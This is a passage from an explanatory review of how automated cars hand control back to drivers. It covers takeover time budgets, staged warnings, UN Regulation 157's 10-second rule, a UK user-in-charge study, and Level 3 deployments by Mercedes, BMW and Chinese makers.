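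All nine crashes happened in the groups with shorter budgets. More than 60% of the drivers in those groups failed to make the right turn, compared with fewer than 5% of drivers with 7 seconds. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Drivers who saw the images took control an average of 0.7 to 1.4 seconds later than drivers with the same budgets who saw no images, but they had two crashes instead of seven.

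Of the eight crashes into the stationary car, six happened with a budget of 6 seconds and two with a budget of 4. The drivers with 6 seconds were on their first drive, while those with 4 had already practised. The experiment therefore supports 7 seconds over the shorter budgets taken together, but it cannot separate the effect of each budget from the effect of practice.

Tanshi and Söffker took 7 seconds as correct for the least experienced driver, both for the stationary car and for the right turn. They then solved for the missing values in this sum, in which every term is in seconds:

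budget = reaction time + experience + 1.9 × other road users + 0.2 × junctions + speed + handheld device − practice.

Consider a driver with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and moderate experience (1.5 seconds), on a first takeover and with no device in hand. For a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h with two other road users involved, the budget is

0.2 + 1.5 + (2 × 1.9) + 1 = 6.5 seconds.

A handheld device would add 2.7 seconds, about twice the average effect in the meta-analysis of 129 studies.

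The formula is easy to inspect, and a car could take several of its terms from sensors and maps. But Tanshi and Söffker fitted two unknown values to two situations, so the formula's match with both was guaranteed and does not test it. They calculated the 0.4-second deduction for practice by multiplying 7 seconds by a statistical effect size of 0.053. That effect size is a share of the variation between takeover times, so multiplying it by a time budget does not give a saving in seconds.

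The formula can also produce budgets that are too short to use. In one of Tanshi and Söffker's examples, a practised driver approaching a junction at 50 km/h with no other road users would get 1.75 seconds. In their experiment, drivers approaching the motorway exit at that speed needed between 2.6 and 4.0 seconds on average just to respond.

### Seeing the problem in time

A car can give long notice only if it detects early enough that it will need the driver. Under the Delft rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds of notice, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 260 m. A car that can detect obstacles only within 200 m has to drive at 77 km/h or slower to give that much notice. The two real cars in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, which warned drivers about half a second before leaving the lane, could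 not have used an adaptive budget. Liang and colleagues limit their proposal to situations that are not time-critical, and say that otherwise the car should immediately issue the request or take evasive action.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a fallback in which the car compares the time available with the total time the driver needs, including the time to stabilise the car. If the available time is too short, the car makes the warning more urgent and starts braking or takes other evasive action. Braking also lengthens the time budget, so the car does not depend entirely on predicting the driver correctly.

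Varying the amount of notice from one request to the next may confuse drivers. Someone who has had 12 seconds several times may get used to finishing an email before taking over, and then be too late when the car gives only 6. Tanshi and Söffker's drivers experienced different budgets, but three drives are too few to form such a habit. A countdown like the one in Saarbrücken could show how urgent each request is. Liang and colleagues recommend that cars present time budgets as uncertain estimates. They also foresee disputes after crashes, in which a manufacturer blames the driver for ignoring ample notice and the driver replies that having so much notice encouraged complacency.

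### Warning in two stages

A car can also give slow drivers more time, without predicting who they are, by warning them in two stages. The first signal tells the driver to look up, and the second tells them to take over. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, tested how far apart the two signals should be. Thirty-two drivers aged 19 to 26 played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car travelled at 100 km/h. They heard "attention please" and then, 7 seconds before the hazard, "take over please".

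| Interval between the signals | 3 s | 5 s | 7 s | 9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total notice | 10 s | 12 s | 14 s | 16 s |
| Hands on the wheel, after the first signal | 3.3 s | 3.6 s | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Takeover time, after the second signal | 1.52 s | 1.15 s | 1.25 s | 1.52 s |
| Situational awareness score | 23.7 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

The average driver had a hand on the wheel by the second signal when the interval was 5 seconds or more, but not when it was 3 seconds. Drivers' self-rated awareness was significantly higher with 5 seconds than with 3 and did not improve further with longer intervals. The road was empty apart from the hazard, so drivers in traffic might need a longer interval.

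The slower takeovers with the 9-second interval are the clearest experimental sign of the falling side of the inverted U. Drivers took 0.36 seconds longer than with the 5-second interval, or 10 m of travel, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attention had wandered between the signals. Neither awareness nor peak acceleration became significantly worse. The delay may also be specific to staged warnings, because these drivers had to wait for the second signal, whereas a driver who receives a single request 16 seconds ahead can take over immediately.

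Zhang and colleagues cite two experiments that compared staged warnings with a single request, though they did not make this comparison themselves. In one, drivers took over better and had higher awareness with two stages. In the other, drivers took over faster and had a longer minimum time to collision when a request to monitor the road came before the takeover request. Some of these benefits may come from the earlier notice rather than the staging.

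The first signal also lets the car observe the driver. If the driver looks up and reaches for the wheel, the car can delay the second signal. If the driver keeps playing, the car can send it earlier or start to slow down. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* (2024), which examined alerts before planned motorway exits, recommends encouraging drivers to stop their tasks early and using the moment they look away from those tasks as a predictor. For uncertain hazards, the car can send the first signal before it knows whether it will need the driver. Some of these signals will turn out to be unnecessary, and if that happens often, drivers may learn to ignore them.

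## Level 3 cars and the rules for handing back control

The Delft researchers would have the car adjust the amount of notice to each driver's needs, but the main international rule for Level 3 cars sets the same minimum for everyone. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop.

This rule is part of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers "automated lane keeping systems". These systems steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in January 2023. Later amendments, up to June 2025, concern matters such as data recording and lane changes, and the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022)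 mention no change to the handover timings. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the UK but not China or the United States.

### When the request must come

Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. The car must also issue a request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation.

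If the driver does nothing, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. This may start 10 seconds after the request at the earliest, and the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half as hard as in an emergency stop on a dry road. For a car that keeps a steady speed v until it brakes, the distance from the request to the standstill is therefore at least

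10v + v² / (2 × 4).

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum forward sensing range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | about 350 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 150 m |

A car with a map can easily announce an exit 525 m ahead. It may also slow down during the request, which would shorten these distances.

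The car must wait at least 10 seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins braking, and the driver can still take over while it brakes. At 130 km/h, a car that begins braking after exactly 10 seconds stops 9 seconds later, so the driver has 19 seconds in total to take over.

### Why sudden hazards are different

The rule for planned events cannot cover sudden ones, as the last column of the table shows. At 130 km/h, the sensors need a range of only 150 m, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. A car with that range cannot give 10 seconds' notice of a stationary vehicle.

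The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for stopping. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. If gentler braking can no longer prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary, and it may swerve if that is at least as safe.

The system must also cope with some vehicles that cut in, provided that their sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. It has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

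Δv / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where Δv is the speed difference in metres per second. For a vehicle travelling 40 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.3 seconds, which is less than most drivers need to take over.

In many of the simulator experiments, by contrast, the driver alone had to avoid the obstacle. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the current regulation would have required the car to stop by itself before the crash scene. Braking from 120 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 111 m, and even the 5-second group had 167 m. The experiment shows how drivers perform when the automation leaves an emergency to them, which an approved car should do much less often.

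Handovers can still be sudden. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. If the lane markings disappear, the car must keep driving during the request even though it can no longer read the road properly. Above 60 km/h, the car only has to reduce the potential for a collision with a pedestrian crossing the road, not avoid every collision.

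A driver who hastily takes over just before a hazard can also lose some of the car's protection. The regulation limits this risk by letting the car delay the handover during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. Automatic emergency braking must also stay on after the driver takes over.

### How the warning escalates

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both |
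| By 4 s | Make the warning stronger and add a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s or later | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre, switch on the hazard lights and make the signal more urgent |
| Standstill | Switch off the automation and leave the hazard lights on |

The Saarbrücken comparison of head-up and head-down displays apparently used silent warnings, which would not have been enough under this rule. Shi and colleagues' comparison included beeps, so it is a better guide to approved cars.

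The regulation does not require a head-up display. The request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. An indicator near the driver's line of sight, such as one in the instrument cluster or on the steering wheel rim, must also change, for example by flashing or changing colour. Manufacturers may use other designs if drivers can perceive them equally well.

### What counts as taking over

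A driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car but does not switch off the automation. The car must also have an off switch with some protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when using the switch.

During a takeover request, the driver can take back control just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Any of these counts as being attentive: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving the head mainly towards the driving task.

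This check should stop a driver from taking over by grabbing the wheel while still reading a tablet. But a driver can pass it by looking straight ahead, without knowing what is in the next lane. Many of Kuehn and colleagues' Tetris players looked at the road long before they checked a mirror, so they could have passed the check early.

### Checking the driver and clearing the screens

The car must also check that the driver is able to take over. It has to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must monitor whether the driver is in a suitable driving position, which matters for people who move the seat back to type or relax.

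The car can count the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of activity in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. Otherwise, it must give a distinctive warning, then issue a takeover request if the driver does not react within 15 seconds. With the longest intervals allowed, 45 seconds could pass between the driver's last sign of activity and the request, and another 10 before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car would travel 917 m at 60 km/h or 2 km at 130 km/h. A good camera could detect a sleeping driver much sooner.

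A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, so the check counts them as available. It detects drivers who cannot respond at all, but not the slow responders for whom the Delft researchers want a longer time budget.

When the car issues a takeover request, it must immediately suspend any film, game or other non-driving content on its own screens. This removes one reason for the driver to keep looking away from the road, but it doesn't affect a book or the driver's own phone, which may be harder to put down.

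The car must also record each request, the reason for it, and when the automation ends. It records times in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. These records may help show whether a driver responded before the car began to stop, but they are too coarse to measure the half-second differences that experimenters study.

### The UK study of the "user-in-charge"

In the UK, the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car is a "user-in-charge", a legal role that two official law reform bodies proposed in 2022. A user-in-charge is not legally the driver until they take over. In an earlier government consultation, many respondents doubted that 10 seconds would be enough for someone absorbed in another activity to take back control.

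The Department for Transport study of 97 people, at University College London and Loughborough University, examined which activities were compatible with that limit. Each participant completed eight simulated motorway drives. During these, they watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, sipped water, or moved cotton balls from a packet to a cup to imitate eating popcorn. They also drove without an activity for comparison.

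After 2 to 4 minutes, a beep and a visual alert signalled participants to take over. The car was then travelling either at 68 mph (109 km/h) towards roadworks or at 37 mph (60 km/h) as congestion cleared. Participants had 30 seconds to respond, and nobody told them about the 10-second rule.

Some participants took longer than 10 seconds to take over, so the researchers question whether the rule gives drivers enough time. However, people given 30 seconds and told to take over when they feel ready may take longer than they need. Participants in London took over by using the steering wheel or pedals, whereas those in Loughborough said "Ready to drive" and a researcher gave them control.

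Participants took over quickly after reading magazines and after using phones. They could put a magazine down easily, but they often kept using the phone. Even putting the lid back on a pen could interfere with a prompt and safe takeover. The researchers found no significant effect of particular activities on lane keeping.

The study's summary gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for regaining awareness, taken from its review of earlier research and not from its 97 participants. The lower figure is an average response time from Eriksson and Stanton, and the upper one comes from Lu and colleagues' video clips. The range therefore combines the time people take to act with the time they take to understand the traffic.

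The researchers conclude that some permitted activities may be safe, but that many can impair awareness and delay the takeover, particularly in complex situations such as roadworks. They recommend telling drivers explicitly to stop the activity completely and look around before they start driving. The car's display could help by showing the reason for the request. This advice is sensible but may conflict with a short time limit, because a careful driver who puts everything away could take more than 10 seconds, while one still holding a phone takes 3.

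### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3

Mercedes-Benz received German approval for its Drive Pilot system under Regulation 157 in December 2021 and began selling it the following year. At first the system worked only in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway, at speeds up to 60 km/h. A later version reached 95 km/h in Germany, but above 60 km/h it had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series, which worked at up to 60 km/h on German motorways, including in the dark.

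Both systems let drivers use the car's central screen for activities such as writing emails or watching videos. Drivers could not sleep or leave the seat because they had to remain able to take over.

Drive Pilot's controls were on the steering wheel rim, near where the driver's hands needed to go, and had lights that turned red when the driver had to take over. BMW also combined visual and audible signals. Under the regulation, both cars had to strengthen the warning within 4 seconds of first issuing it and normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting to stop.

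If the driver of a Mercedes did not respond, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on. It then made an emergency call and unlocked the doors so that rescuers could reach someone who had fallen ill. The BMW also slowed gradually and stopped.

A car that stops in its own lane is unlikely to surprise the drivers behind it in a traffic jam, but could cause a serious crash on a fast, open motorway. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest types of manoeuvre, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

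In early 2026, both makers left Level 3 out of their new flagship models, citing low demand and limited use. The systems worked only in motorway jams, so they were of little value to drivers who rarely met one. Because the stated reasons were commercial, the withdrawals do not show whether the handovers were safe, and low use left relatively little experience of real takeovers from which to judge.

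### What replaced them, and where Level 3 continues

Mercedes-Benz and BMW turned to supervised (Level 2) systems. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the approval rules for these systems and took effect in September 2024. A UN working party endorsed wider rules in January 2026. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warns in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the wider rules allow risky "Level 2++" technology, as the most capable supervised systems are informally called.

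Requiring drivers to supervise the car avoids the problem of calling their attention back from a film, but only if they watch the road and understand that they must act. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, some drivers crashed even though they were watching the road.

Japan was the first country with a Level 3 car on the market. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons there in 2021, with a system for slow motorway traffic. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*, reports that Japanese makers intend to introduce supervised "Level 2++" cars from the 2027 financial year.

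In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for limited use, a Changan car at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that an official of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, called Level 3 the necessary route to mass-market self-driving cars.

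Much of the other activity in China is still testing. According to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), BYD has put several vehicles on the road under its permit. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 333 m during 10 seconds' notice. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) announced a debut in July, but *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Volkswagen had just received a test permit in Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027.

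China does not apply Regulation 157, so cars do not have to meet the UN's 10-second minimum to be approved there. In August 2026, China released its own mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum also went beyond lane keeping by adopting what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs notes that late changes to the new UN regulation, number 185, affected its fallback requirements, which cover what happens when the automation can't continue.

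Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. In principle, a maker of a car that still needs a driver could use a safety case, with data on how its customers respond, to justify how much notice its system gives before handing back control.
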